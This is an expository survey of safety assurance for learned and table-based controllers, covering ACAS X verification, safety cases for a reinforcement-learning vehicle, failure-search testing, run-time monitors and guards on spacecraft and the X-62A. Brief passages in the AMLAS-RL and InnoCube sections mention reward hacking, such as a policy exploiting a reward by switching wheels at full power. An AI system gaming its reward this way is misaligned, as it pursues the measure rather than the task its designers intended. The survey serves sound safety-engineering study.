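A search that finds no failure does not show that none exists. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the development team to prove safety for a simplified class of encounters (*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2015). They modelled the aircraft as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions such as a new advisory, and checked the proofs with the theorem prover KeYmaera.

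The proofs assume that:

- the system knows the positions and speeds exactly
- neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed
- the intruder also keeps a constant vertical speed
- the pilot follows a normal advisory within five seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity

For each advisory, they worked out a safe region, the set of situations in which following it will prevent a near collision. Suppose two aircraft fly towards each other at the same altitude, and one receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the pilot reacts at once and accelerates at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared, the aircraft reaches this speed after 3.1 seconds, having climbed 39 feet. At any later time t, it has climbed 25t − 39 feet, so it gains the necessary 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. The advisory is safe if the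 aircraft will take longer than that to come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. At a closing speed of 800 feet per second, they must start at least about 4,950 feet apart.

The pilot may climb faster than this, but that only increases the separation from an intruder below, so the region covers every way of following the advisory. Under the assumptions, the theorem guarantees that no near collision can occur as long as each new advisory is in its safe region when the system issues it.

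Jeannin and colleagues then compared the regions with the actual table. The version they examined combined two smaller tables with about 38 million and 700,000 points, which gave 648,591,384,375 combinations to check. Simulating every possible future from each point would have been impossible, but the safe regions reduced each check to simple arithmetic.

With a three-second pilot delay, either the table's advisory was provably safe or no available advisory was at 97.7% of the points. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table chose an advisory outside its safe region even though another would have been provably safe. With no delay, this happened at 2.4% of the points.

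In one case, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. The intruder is 1,200 feet above and descending at 50 feet per second, while the own aircraft is climbing at the same rate. Without an advisory, they would cross in altitude and be about 1,020 feet apart vertically when they passed 22 seconds later. The table advises the pilot not to climb. The own aircraft rises another 155 feet before levelling off, while the intruder descends 1,111 feet, so they pass within about 66 feet vertically. The researchers traced this to an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began to improve it.

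The 2.3% is not a probability of failure, because real encounters are not spread evenly over the grid, which has more points where the aircraft are close. The analysis also assumes that the pilot follows an advisory indefinitely. In practice, ACAS X can strengthen or reverse an advisory a second later, which would have corrected many of the counterexamples. The proof therefore identified decisions that needed further examination, but did not establish how dangerous they were.

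The comparison also left out the adjustments ACAS X makes during flight and all the states between grid points. Interpolation can produce an advisory that is not the best at any neighbouring grid point. Suppose three advisories have scores of 0, 10 and 4 at one point and 10, 0 and 4 at the next, where lower is better. Halfway between, their scores are 5, 5 and 4, so the third is best.

Later proofs relaxed some of the assumptions. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, also accept an advisory if a later one can still correct it. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, model the encounter as a game between the two pilots and allow the intruder to manoeuvre, even in the worst possible way. They identify regions from which they prove the other pilot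 can still avoid a collision. The proof requires a limit on the intruder's acceleration because escape from a more agile aircraft can't be guaranteed.

### Neural networks in place of the table

The optimiser's full output takes up hundreds of gigabytes. ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, also gives horizontal advisories, and its horizontal table still exceeds 2 gigabytes after a 180-fold reduction in the number of points. A recent flight computer may have only 512 megabytes of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to approximate the table. This saves memory, but a network may give the wrong advisory in untested situations.

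Reluplex, published in 2017, was the first solver of its type designed to check deep networks. The ACAS Xu networks consist of many units that output max(0, x), so each unit is either off, with an output of zero, or passes its input on unchanged. Once a solver fixes which units are on, the whole network becomes a linear formula that it can check exactly. For example, to show that

max(0, 2x − 1) − x

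is never positive for x between 0 and 0.9, a solver can consider two cases. If x is at most 0.5, the expression equals −x. Otherwise it equals x − 1. Neither can be positive in its range. With 300 units, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to, but it can still need exponential time.

Its developers used it to prove ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. A typical property concerns a single decision, such as giving no alert when the intruder is distant and much slower. Genin, Papusha and colleagues count about 50 verified safety properties in later work and note that the networks have become a standard benchmark for such solvers (*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*). A network can satisfy all these properties and still differ from the table on inputs they do not cover. As with the frozen gearbox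 table, checking single decisions does not establish what happens over a whole encounter.

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, take a more direct approach called a safety net. They run the network on every point of the original table and store the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. In use, the system checks this list of exceptions first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The combined system therefore agrees with the table at every grid point, and the network's accuracy affects only the length of the list.

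They tested this on HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical advisories. In HCAS, the networks were right at 99.65% of the 2.2 million points, which left roughly 7,500 exceptions. In VCAS, they were right at 97.77% of the 36 million points, which left roughly 810,000. The complete safety nets took up 4.8 mebibytes for HCAS and 223 for VCAS (a mebibyte is slightly more than a megabyte).

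The researchers used the same points for training and testing. This would be a serious mistake with an ordinary classifier, but here the table supplies the right answer for every input the system accepts, so there are no unseen cases. The system rounds each real situation to the nearest grid point, whereas ACAS X interpolates, so the guarantee does not cover agreement with the original system between grid points. The safety net also reproduces any bad advice in the table.

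The saving in memory is less certain. Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4 gibibytes or more that a full ACAS X table needs, but HCAS and VCAS are much smaller systems. A plain list with one byte for the advisory at each grid point would need only about 2 mebibytes for HCAS and 35 for VCAS, less than the safety nets. More compact storage could reduce the VCAS safety net to an estimated 20 mebibytes. The full systems have far more states, so these experiments do not show whether a safety net for ACAS Xu would fit in a flight computer.

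Another August 2026 study from the same institute examines whether test data match the conditions in which the system will operate. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, divide the range of each input into bins and compare the share of data in each bin with a target share. One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

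D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P is the target share and Q the observed share. It is zero when the two match. If half of all intruders should come from ahead and half from behind, but 90% of the test cases come from ahead, D is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Stefani and colleagues treat 0.5 or more as a failure.

They applied the measure to data from earlier HCAS and VCAS simulations. Four of the eight inputs failed and four matched well. Relative altitude in VCAS had a divergence of 1.04 even though the data filled about 90% of its bins, because most cases were within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude. Only one input, the relative heading in HCAS, failed on a second measure that is less sensitive to nearly empty bins.

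The researchers set the targets by expert judgement because they had no suitable operational data. A mismatch may therefore mean that the target was wrong. A tester may also want more cases at similar altitudes than occur in ordinary flight, since that is where collisions happen. The study considered each input separately, so it could not detect missing combinations, such as a fast climb during a head-on approach.

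### Acceptance and use

RTCA, a US organisation that writes aviation standards, accepted ACAS X on September 20, 2018. The standard, DO-385, covers ACAS Xa and ACAS Xo, a companion mode for special operations such as approaches to closely spaced runways. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, published it as ED-256. The FAA's corresponding equipment approval, TSO-C219, took effect in February 2020.

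*Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), a presentation by an FAA official, reports that by September 2023 the agency had received no applications for certification under TSO-C219, although US operating rules already allowed ACAS Xa and the FAA had stopped accepting new applications for TCAS equipment in March 2022. A revised approval, TSO-C219a, was under review to match a planned European one. European rules still required TCAS.

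| Variant | Intended aircraft | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa and Xo | Large aircraft | Standard since 2018; no US equipment certified by September 2023; change to European rules proposed in 2024 |
| ACAS Xu | Unmanned aircraft | Standard (DO-386) since 2020; US radar standard to support it in force since February 2026 |
| ACAS sXu | Small unmanned aircraft | In development in September 2023 |
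| ACAS Xr | Helicopters and air taxis | In development in 2025 |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed the rule change in *Opinion No 03/2024* (2024), and FlightGlobal reports that airlines would not have to install the new system. Unmanned Airspace describes an FAA update that includes the radar standard. In 2025, Katz and colleagues still referred to TCAS as the system that airliners must carry. They also cite the January 2025 collision between a regional jet and an army helicopter over Washington, in which TCAS worked as designed, as a reason to complete ACAS Xr.

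### Why the table was easier to accept than a learned policy

The table does not change in flight. The standard includes the decision logic as computer code, so a manufacturer must show that its equipment reproduces this logic but need not justify the optimisation again. To update the system, the developers produce a new table, which they can test in the same simulations. A policy that continued to learn in use would come to differ from the one the standards committees had examined.

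Engineers could also inspect the model behind the table. When the proofs revealed a bad "do not climb" advisory, the team could trace it to the estimate of horizontal timing. A policy trained by trial and error in a complex simulator usually has no separate list of transition probabilities to inspect. Its decisions come from thousands or millions of network weights, so engineers may be able to reproduce a bad decision without finding its cause.

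TCAS also helped by providing a baseline that regulators already accepted. ACAS Xa uses the same inputs and issues the same kinds of advisories, so testers could swap one system for the other in a simulator. They could also build realistic tests from years of radar recordings of real aircraft coming close to each other. A learned policy for a new task often has neither an accepted predecessor nor such data.

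ACAS X also has a narrow role. Air traffic control normally keeps aircraft apart, and a pilot carries out its advisories. Maggard notes that because the FAA counts on air traffic control and on pilots watching for other aircraft, it tolerates a higher probability of equipment failure than it usually would for faults this severe. An aircraft flown by a policy with no pilot on board would lack the pilot's lookout.

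The networks for ACAS Xu are as hard to interpret as other neural networks, but a checker can still compare them with the table they are meant to reproduce. A network that learns its policy directly from trials has no such table to check against.

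## A safety case for a simulated vehicle trained by reinforcement learning

The developers of ACAS X could compare it with an accepted predecessor and test it on traffic modelled from months of radar recordings. Developers of a controller for a new task usually have neither, so they must argue from scratch that it is safe enough to use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York, gives a method for building such an argument. They wrote it for supervised learning, the kind of training that produces classifiers. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues adapt the method to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL and try it on a simulated delivery vehicle, which failed some of the method's checks.

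The vehicle has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. It should also keep out of eight unsafe zones, which could damage the goods it carries. Each mission places the vehicle, goal, zones and obstacle at random. Sensors scan 16 directions for each of the goal, the zones and the obstacle, so the policy receives 48 numbers. It returns a speed for each of the vehicle's two wheels. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.

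### A claim, its argument and its evidence

A safety case is an assurance case about safety. As Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, it supports a claim about a system in a particular setting. The argument breaks the claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly, and it states the assumptions along the way. A simplified case for the vehicle's collision limit might run:

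- **Claim:** the probability of a collision is at most 0.1 per mission.
- **Setting:** one obstacle and eight unsafe zones at random positions, with a policy that no longer changes.
- **Argument:** the vehicle rarely collides on typical missions, or on missions that start close to the obstacle, where the danger is greatest.
- **Evidence:** 27 collisions in 500 random missions, and 19 in 250 missions that started close to the obstacle.
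- **Assumption:** the simulator reproduces the vehicle's movements and sensor readings.

A critic can then challenge one part at a time. The 27 collisions in 500 missions support the claim, because the binomial bound used for classifiers puts the collision rate below about 7.4% with 95% confidence. The 19 collisions in 250 missions near the obstacle give a bound of about 11%. The observed rate there, 7.6%, is within the limit, but 250 missions are too few to show that the true rate is also within it.

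AMLAS provides a template for the argument at each of its six stages, with blanks for the details of the system. The full process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians. Templates save work, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

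### Six stages, adapted

| Stage | Supervised learning | Change for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Derive safety requirements from the hazards of the whole system | None |
| 2. Requirements | Turn them into limits on the model's errors | Set limits on sequences of actions |
| 3. Data | Specify and collect datasets | Specify the simulator, and plan the training, internal tests and verification |
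| 4. Learning | Train and select a model | Record the reward function and any cost function |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on new inputs | Follow a plan that the developers have not seen |
| 6. Deployment | Test the whole system and log wrong outputs | Log the sequence of states that led to each failure |

For the first stage, Imrie and colleagues describe a hazard study, a structured review of what could go wrong. It found that spending about 20 time steps or more in unsafe zones during a mission could put the goods at substantial risk. A collision could also endanger the people who recover the damaged vehicle. These findings led to three requirements:

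- The vehicle reaches the goal before its energy runs out with a probability of at least 0.6.
- It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- It collides with the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1.

The third is a paraphrase. The original wording rules out a collision "on any mission with probability of 0.1", which, read literally, could mean that the vehicle avoids a collision only one time in ten. The formula for the later check shows that 0.1 is meant as an upper limit on the probability of a collision. "On any mission" could also mean either each mission separately or all of them together. The measured rate of 5.4% per mission is below 0.1, but it gives a 10.5% chance of at least one collision in two missions, which is above the limit.

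In the second stage, a developer of an object detector would translate "the car must stop for pedestrians" into an acceptable rate of missed pedestrians. A similar translation is not possible for the simulated vehicle because there is no list of correct wheel speeds. A turn towards the obstacle may be harmless if the next action turns away, so the requirements have to cover whole missions. These requirements are the same as those for the whole system because the policy controls the vehicle completely. The two sets would overlap less if the policy only steered.

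AMLAS has four criteria for a dataset: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Imrie and colleagues apply them to the simulator and training plan that produce the vehicle's experience. The simulator must provide inputs like those the vehicle will receive in use (relevance), behave like the real world (accuracy) and cover the conditions the vehicle will meet (completeness). The training plan must make the vehicle encounter enough different situations (balance).

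Three plans then replaced the separate datasets for training, testing and verification. The training plan consisted of 500 missions of up to 500 steps each, which was twice the energy limit, to allow more exploration. The developers would then test the policy on 1,000 random missions. A separate team planned the verification, which would use 500 random missions, 250 missions starting 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, and a mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour. The developers could not see this plan, so they could not adjust the policy to pass the verification.

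### Penalties and cost limits

The policy came from a method called deep deterministic policy gradient. One neural network chooses the wheel speeds, and another estimates future reward, much like the table in Q-learning. At each step, the vehicle earned

β × (previous distance to the goal − new distance) − penalty,

where β is a constant. The penalty was 0.1 in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. Leaving aside penalties and discounting, the rewards for a whole mission add up to β times the difference between the first and last distances. The vehicle therefore can't gain by moving back and forth.

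The printed formula subtracts negative penalties, which would reward collisions. The formulas for the later check also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. These are probably misprints, because the reported results fit the intended formulas. Software would not have caught them, because the reversed formulas are just as valid mathematically.

It is hard to know in advance how large a penalty should be. A constrained Markov decision process avoids the problem by keeping costs separate from rewards. It adds a cost function C and a limit d to the usual model, and the learner looks for the policy that

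maximises E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)] while keeping E[Σ γᵗC(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

A common training method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when the cost is below the limit. Imrie and colleagues describe this method but used fixed penalties for the vehicle.

Suppose a direct route earns a reward of 10 and takes 30 steps through unsafe zones, while a detour earns 8 and takes 5. With a fixed penalty of 0.05 per unsafe step, the direct route scores 8.5 and the detour 7.75, so the vehicle takes the direct route and breaks the 20-step limit. A learner constrained by that limit would raise the penalty, λ, to 0.08, where the two routes score the same.

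However, the limit applies to the average cost. The best policy in this example takes the direct route on 60% of missions, which keeps the average at the limit (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20) but breaks the 20-step rule on each of those missions. If the rule is meant for every mission, designers can assign a cost of 1 to each mission that goes over 20 steps. Without discounting, the expected cost is then the probability of breaking the rule, so d limits that probability directly. The policy would also need to know how many steps it had already used.

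### The vehicle's results

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' test (1,000 missions) | Random starts (500) | Starts near obstacle (250) | Mathematical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 per mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

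Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle generally met its requirements but failed the first two when it started near the obstacle. They advise returning to the third stage to revise the plans, so the vehicle never reached deployment.

The evidence for the first requirement is weak even on random missions. The vehicle succeeded in 304 of 500, but one with a true success rate of 58% would do at least that well about one time in nine. To support a rate of at least 60% with 95% confidence, the vehicle would have needed about 320 successes. The failure near the obstacle is equally uncertain. A vehicle with a true rate of exactly 60% would score 57.6% or lower about one time in four.

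The tests do not show whether the second requirement is met, because the team reported only averages. If nine missions in ten spent 5 steps in unsafe zones and the tenth spent 110, the average would be 15.5, yet one mission in ten would far exceed the limit. The average of 15.51 steps across the 500 random missions shows only that at most about 78% of them reached 20 steps. The team could have settled this by counting the missions that exceeded the limit.

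Of the random missions, 60.8% reached the goal, 5.4% ended in a collision, and the remaining third or so ended with the vehicle out of energy. Successful missions in the developers' test took an average of about 89 of the 250 available steps, so the vehicles that ran out of energy were probably stuck or wandering rather than just a little slow.

For the mathematical model, the verification team reduced each situation to four quantities: the stage of the journey, the remaining energy, and the distances to the obstacle and to an unsafe zone. They used 5,000 further missions to estimate the probabilities of moving between these simplified states. A probabilistic model checker, PRISM, then calculated the chances of reaching the goal and of colliding. This calculation assumes that the simplified state contains everything that affects what happens next. But a vehicle 0.15 metres from the obstacle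 may be driving towards it or away from it, and the model does not distinguish the two cases.

If the vehicle had passed, the sixth stage would have tested it as part of the whole delivery system. Imrie and colleagues suggest looking for signs of reward hacking, such as a vehicle that always drives in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries the goods. They also suggest overriding unsafe actions, an approach that aircraft controllers use.

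### Using evolution to find failures

The verification team used its judgement to choose starting points near the obstacle. An automated search might find dangerous situations that people would not think of, as adaptive stress testing did for ACAS X. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, which uses a genetic algorithm to search for such situations.

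Each candidate is an episode, the sequence of states and actions in one run. The search starts with 1,500 ordinary runs and favours episodes with any of these features:

- a low total reward
- a high predicted probability of a safety violation
- a small gap between the policy's preference for its chosen action and for the next best one

Reward alone would be a poor guide to safety. Zolfagharian's thesis, *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (2024), gives the example of a car that earns more reward by ignoring a stop sign and arriving sooner.

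STARLA combines two episodes at a point where the policy's Q-values for their states are similar. It divides the Q-value of every action by a constant d, rounds up, and treats two states as the same if all the results match. With d = 5 and two actions, Q-values of (12, 7) and (14, 9) both become (3, 2), so the search can join the first half of one episode to the second half of the other. Values of (16, 9) become (4, 2) and do not match. To mutate an episode, STARLA slightly changes one state, for example by moving a cart, and runs the policy from there.

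Joined episodes may be impossible in practice, so STARLA replays the final ones in the simulator. If the policy chooses a different action from the one in the episode, STARLA gives it the recorded state instead of the actual state. If the policy still chooses a different action, STARLA discards the episode. Zolfagharian and colleagues justify this substitution by comparing it to sensor error, and report that 94% of the substituted states in one task had a cosine distance below 0.25 from the actual state. However, cosine distance ignores size, so a state in which a cart's position, speed and other values were all ten times larger would have a distance of zero from the original.

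STARLA found more failing episodes than random testing on two standard problems. In Cart-Pole, a policy balances a pole on a cart, and an episode fails if the cart moves too far from the centre. With 5,441 runs, STARLA found 2,367 failing episodes on average, compared with 1,789 for random testing. In Mountain Car, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill without crossing the edge on the other side. With 2,948 runs, STARLA found 466 failing episodes and random testing found 390. These totals exclude STARLA's 1,500 initial runs. Counting them reduces its advantage from 32% to 25% in Cart-Pole and from 19% to 11% in Mountain Car.

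Both policies failed often, on about 33% and 13% of random runs, so the experiments don't show how well STARLA would find rare failures. Many of the failures it found may also be variations on a few, a problem that later work addresses. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) presents a search for failures that are both likely and different from one another. *DreamTest* (2026) points out that a search that starts from known failures may just find them again, and that failures recorded during training may no longer occur with the final policy. It reruns each case with that policy and counts only new failures.

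For the delivery vehicle, such a search could supply starting points for the targeted tests. It would need some adaptation, because STARLA requires a short list of possible actions but the vehicle's wheel speeds vary continuously. The random missions would still be needed to estimate the failure rate.

### Predicting violations during a run

A companion system, SMARLA (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023), tries to predict violations while a policy is running. It groups states by their Q-values in the same way and lists the groups the policy has visited so far in the run. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that each predict whether the run will end in a violation, estimates the risk from this list. The researchers trained the forest on thousands of earlier runs with known outcomes.

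SMARLA can raise an alarm when the average of the trees' estimates reaches 50%, or when the top or bottom of a 95% confidence interval around that average does. The top of the interval gives the earliest warning, and the researchers used it to monitor 1,000 new runs of each task, including driving a simulated car on a three-lane highway.

| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average steps left after an alarm |
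|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104.5 |
| Mountain Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74.2 |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3.1 |

The monitor worked very well on the two simple tasks but missed almost a third of the highway collisions. About half of its highway alarms were false, and some of the correct ones left only one step to react. In Cart-Pole, using the bottom of the interval removed all the false alarms but delayed the average warning from step 41 to step 57.

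The confidence interval describes only the uncertainty in the average of the trees' estimates, so adding more trees narrows it even if the forest has learned nothing more about the danger. The grouping also hides some differences between states. If a policy gives the same Q-values to a safe state and a dangerous one, SMARLA can distinguish them only by the states that came before.

### Deploy, do not deploy or abstain

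Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, propose a rule for turning test results into one of three decisions: deploy the policy, reject it, or abstain and use a conventional controller. They tested the rule on simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant.

The operator first states the expected operating conditions and the highest acceptable failure rate, here 5%. For each policy, the system then runs about 150 simulations, concentrating on conditions near the border between success and failure. A neural network uses a summary of these simulations to give the policy a risk score p between 0 and 1.

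To find out how far to trust the scores, the researchers tested 500 other policies under the expected conditions. A policy with an acceptable failure rate received an error of 0, whatever its score, and an unacceptable one received an error of 1 − p. They sorted the 500 errors and took the 451st smallest as a safety margin, q. The rule is then:

- deploy if p + q ≤ 0.05
- reject if p > 0.05
- abstain otherwise

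If a new policy resembles a random draw from the same pool, its error exceeds q at most 10% of the time. Any bad policy that the rule approves has an error above q, so the probability that a policy is both bad and approved is at most 10%.

The rule works well only if the scores are extreme. If 100 of the 500 policies are bad, the 400 smallest errors are 0 and q is the 51st smallest error among the bad policies. The rule can then approve a new policy only if at least 51 of the bad policies scored 0.95 or higher. If fewer than 50 are bad, q is 0 and the rule never abstains.

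In the simulations, 4.4% of the approved policies were bad, and the rule gave a definite answer for 88.6% of policies. For the closest alternative, the figures were 8.6% and 79.8%. The 10% in the guarantee is a share of all policies, not just the approved ones, so if the rule approved only one policy in five, half of those could be bad without breaking the guarantee.

The guarantee also fails if developers submit only their best policy, because that policy is not a random draw. Developers who follow AMLAS-RL do this in its fourth stage. They could still test the policy on 152 new simulations drawn from the expected conditions, which would not require 500 other policies. If it failed at most twice, the binomial bound would put its failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence.

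### If the simulator is wrong

Imrie and colleagues state that their simulator, Safety-Gymnasium, can model the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. This is reasonable for a vehicle that exists only in the simulator, but would be a major assumption about a real one. The random missions, the targeted missions and the mathematical model all rely on this assumption, so their agreement provides little reassurance. Three independent methods that each had a 10% chance of being misleading would all mislead together one time in a thousand, but if their only source of error were a shared simulator, they would do so one time in ten.

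The DEPLOY-RL results indicate how much such an error can matter. When Jang and colleagues changed the operating conditions by 10%, the share of bad policies among those approved rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. With a 30% change it reached 19.4%, although regular recalibration reduced this to 9.2%. They describe the guarantee as relative to the simulator and recommend running a policy alongside the existing controller before giving it control.

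An assurance case records the assumption that the simulator is accurate and shows which claims depend on it, but does not make the simulator more accurate. A reviewer can then ask for measurements from a real vehicle, and engineers know what to recheck if the measurements disagree. This helps only if the reviewer insists on an answer. The vehicle's case stated that the simulator was perfect where it should have given evidence about the simulator.

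Work on robot swarms offers a better way to fill it. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adapts AMLAS to swarms, using the example of robots that store and fetch coats in a public cloakroom. The main difficulty is emergence. The group's behaviour results from many interactions, and engineers may be unable to predict it from a single robot's program, whether that program was written by hand or evolved. The requirements therefore apply to the whole swarm. For example, one requires that fewer than 10% of the robots stand still outside the delivery area at any time. The final stage also includes a log of expected differences between the tests and reality.

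In a follow-up, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared a mathematical model, two simulators and real robots. They ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator and 10 in a more detailed one, each with five robots and three carriers, the platforms that hold the coats. In the simple simulator, a carrier vanishes after delivery, while in the detailed one it stays on the floor, where it can get in the way. If the swarm met a requirement only when the carriers vanished, that would reveal a fault in the simple simulator that running more trials in it could not.

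## Learned controllers in aircraft and spacecraft: guards during operation

The simulated delivery vehicle met its collision limit on random missions but still did worse when it started near the obstacle, and testers can't try every starting point. Engineers who fly learned controllers therefore add a guard that takes over before the controller breaks a safety limit. They call this run-time assurance. It lets them use a learned policy without proving that the policy is safe, as long as they have a second controller that is safe.

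### The monitor and the backup

Run-time assurance has four parts: an untrusted controller, a trusted backup, a monitor, and a condition for switching to the backup. The untrusted controller can be a person. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that some military jets have systems to protect pilots who become disoriented or lose consciousness in hard turns. If the monitor predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, the backup rolls the wings level and pulls up.

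Suppose a learned policy drives a car towards a wall at v = 10 metres per second. The brakes can slow the car by at most a = 5 metres per second squared, and they take d = 0.5 seconds to respond. The car travels v·d = 5 metres during the delay and v²/(2a) = 10 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore act while the distance left is more than

v·d + v²/(2a) = 15 metres.

At each check, the guard does the following:

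1. The monitor reads the car's speed and its distance from the wall.
2. It calculates the stopping distance and adds the distance the car could cover before the next check. With ten checks per second, this adds 1 metre.
3. If the distance left is more than this total of 16 metres, the policy's command goes through.
4. Otherwise, the backup brakes until the car stops.

If the car passes one check, it can still stop in time at the next one, so it never hits the wall. If the policy can accelerate between checks or during the delay, the margin must cover that too. The argument doesn't depend on how the policy works, so it holds for any policy, including one that is still learning.

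### Three craft that have flown

| | Astrobee | InnoCube | X-62A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned task | Moving and docking inside the space station | Turning a satellite to a given orientation | Air combat manoeuvres |
| Checks on the ground | Simulators, then a robot on an air-bearing table | Simulation | Simulation, first of the software and then with flight hardware |
| Backup | The robot's standard controller | Switching off | Safety pilots |
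| Time in use | About 7 minutes | At most 15 minutes per session | 21 flights in 2022–2023 |
| Takeovers | One, automatic | None | None during dogfights |

Astrobee is a cube-shaped NASA robot, about 30 cm across, that flies around the International Space Station using electric fans. On May 27, 2025, a team from the US Naval Research Laboratory replaced the robot's controller with a learned policy, as Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) report in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*. The policy receives the robot's position and orientation errors and its velocities, and returns a force and a torque. During training, the reward increased when the policy reduced the errors and decreased when the robot moved fast. The team also varied the goals and the robot's mass during training so that the policy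 would tolerate differences between the simulator and the real robot.

On the ground, an identical robot floated on air over a granite table, so it could slide and turn but not rise or tip. It drifted sideways on a 0.3-metre move but stayed within Astrobee's limits for success. In orbit, the policy undocked the robot, turned it 20° each way and moved it half a metre. The first attempt to dock then failed. The position error exceeded a preset threshold, so the software switched to the standard controller, which held the robot still. A human operator started a second attempt, which succeeded.

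The switch to the standard controller worked, but the team could not establish why the docking had failed. They suspect an error in the robot's estimate of its own position. The standard controller uses the same estimate, so a lasting error could have affected it too. The flight showed that the learned policy could do the job, but the policy was less accurate than the standard controller in the team's comparisons.

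InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite built by two German universities, turns by speeding up or slowing down three internal wheels. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that was trained entirely in simulation, uploaded to the satellite, and first used in orbit on October 30, 2025. The policy brought the satellite within 1° of its target on every axis in 114 seconds and held it there for the remaining 276 seconds of the recorded run.

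The guard, called the Safety Cage, limits the wheels' speed and torque and the length of each session. It also shuts the policy off if the satellite spins faster than 20° per second, which could strain the antennas. After a shutdown the satellite tumbles, which is a safe backup for InnoCube because it has solar panels on every long side and gains power while tumbling.

The first policy was trained without a limit on spin, so it might have triggered a shutdown on a large turn. The team therefore trained it further, with a penalty for spinning faster than 10° per second. They also penalized abrupt changes in the commands, to stop the policy from exploiting the new reward by switching the wheels back and forth at full power.

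In December, the revised policy made seven turns in one session, the last six from the same starting orientation. It took 66 seconds on average to settle, compared with 34 in simulation. Some wheels took up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on, and others stuck at low speeds. The simulator included neither problem. The policy still settled within 1° every time. However, the satellite measured its orientation by adding up gyroscope readings, without an outside reference such as the stars, so the figures don't include any error from gyroscope drift.

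InnoCube's standard controller settled within 1° on only 5 of 13 turns, but its designers needed it to be accurate only to 17° and had not tuned it to do better. The Safety Cage never had to act. Djebko and colleagues describe 15 turns with the revised policy. Even if these were independent, 15 successes would support only an upper limit of about 18% on the chance of a shutdown per turn.

### The X-62A

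The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force has modified so that software can fly it. In December 2022, it flew with AI agents from four developers in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, according to *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The programme's manager reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations, which he said were to be expected. The developers had first tested their agents in software simulations, then in simulations connected to real flight hardware, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

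By September 2023, the aircraft had made 21 test flights. It started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to simulated dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Defense News (2024) reports that the two pilots aboard the test aircraft never had to take over. In the Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) writes only that the pilots did not need the safety switch during the dogfights.

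These accounts give much less evidence than those for the two spacecraft. They say the agents use machine learning but don't name the training method, and they give no success rates or measured errors. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) does name the method, but it describes a simulation, in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning flies the X-62A with an automatic guard for avoiding another aircraft.

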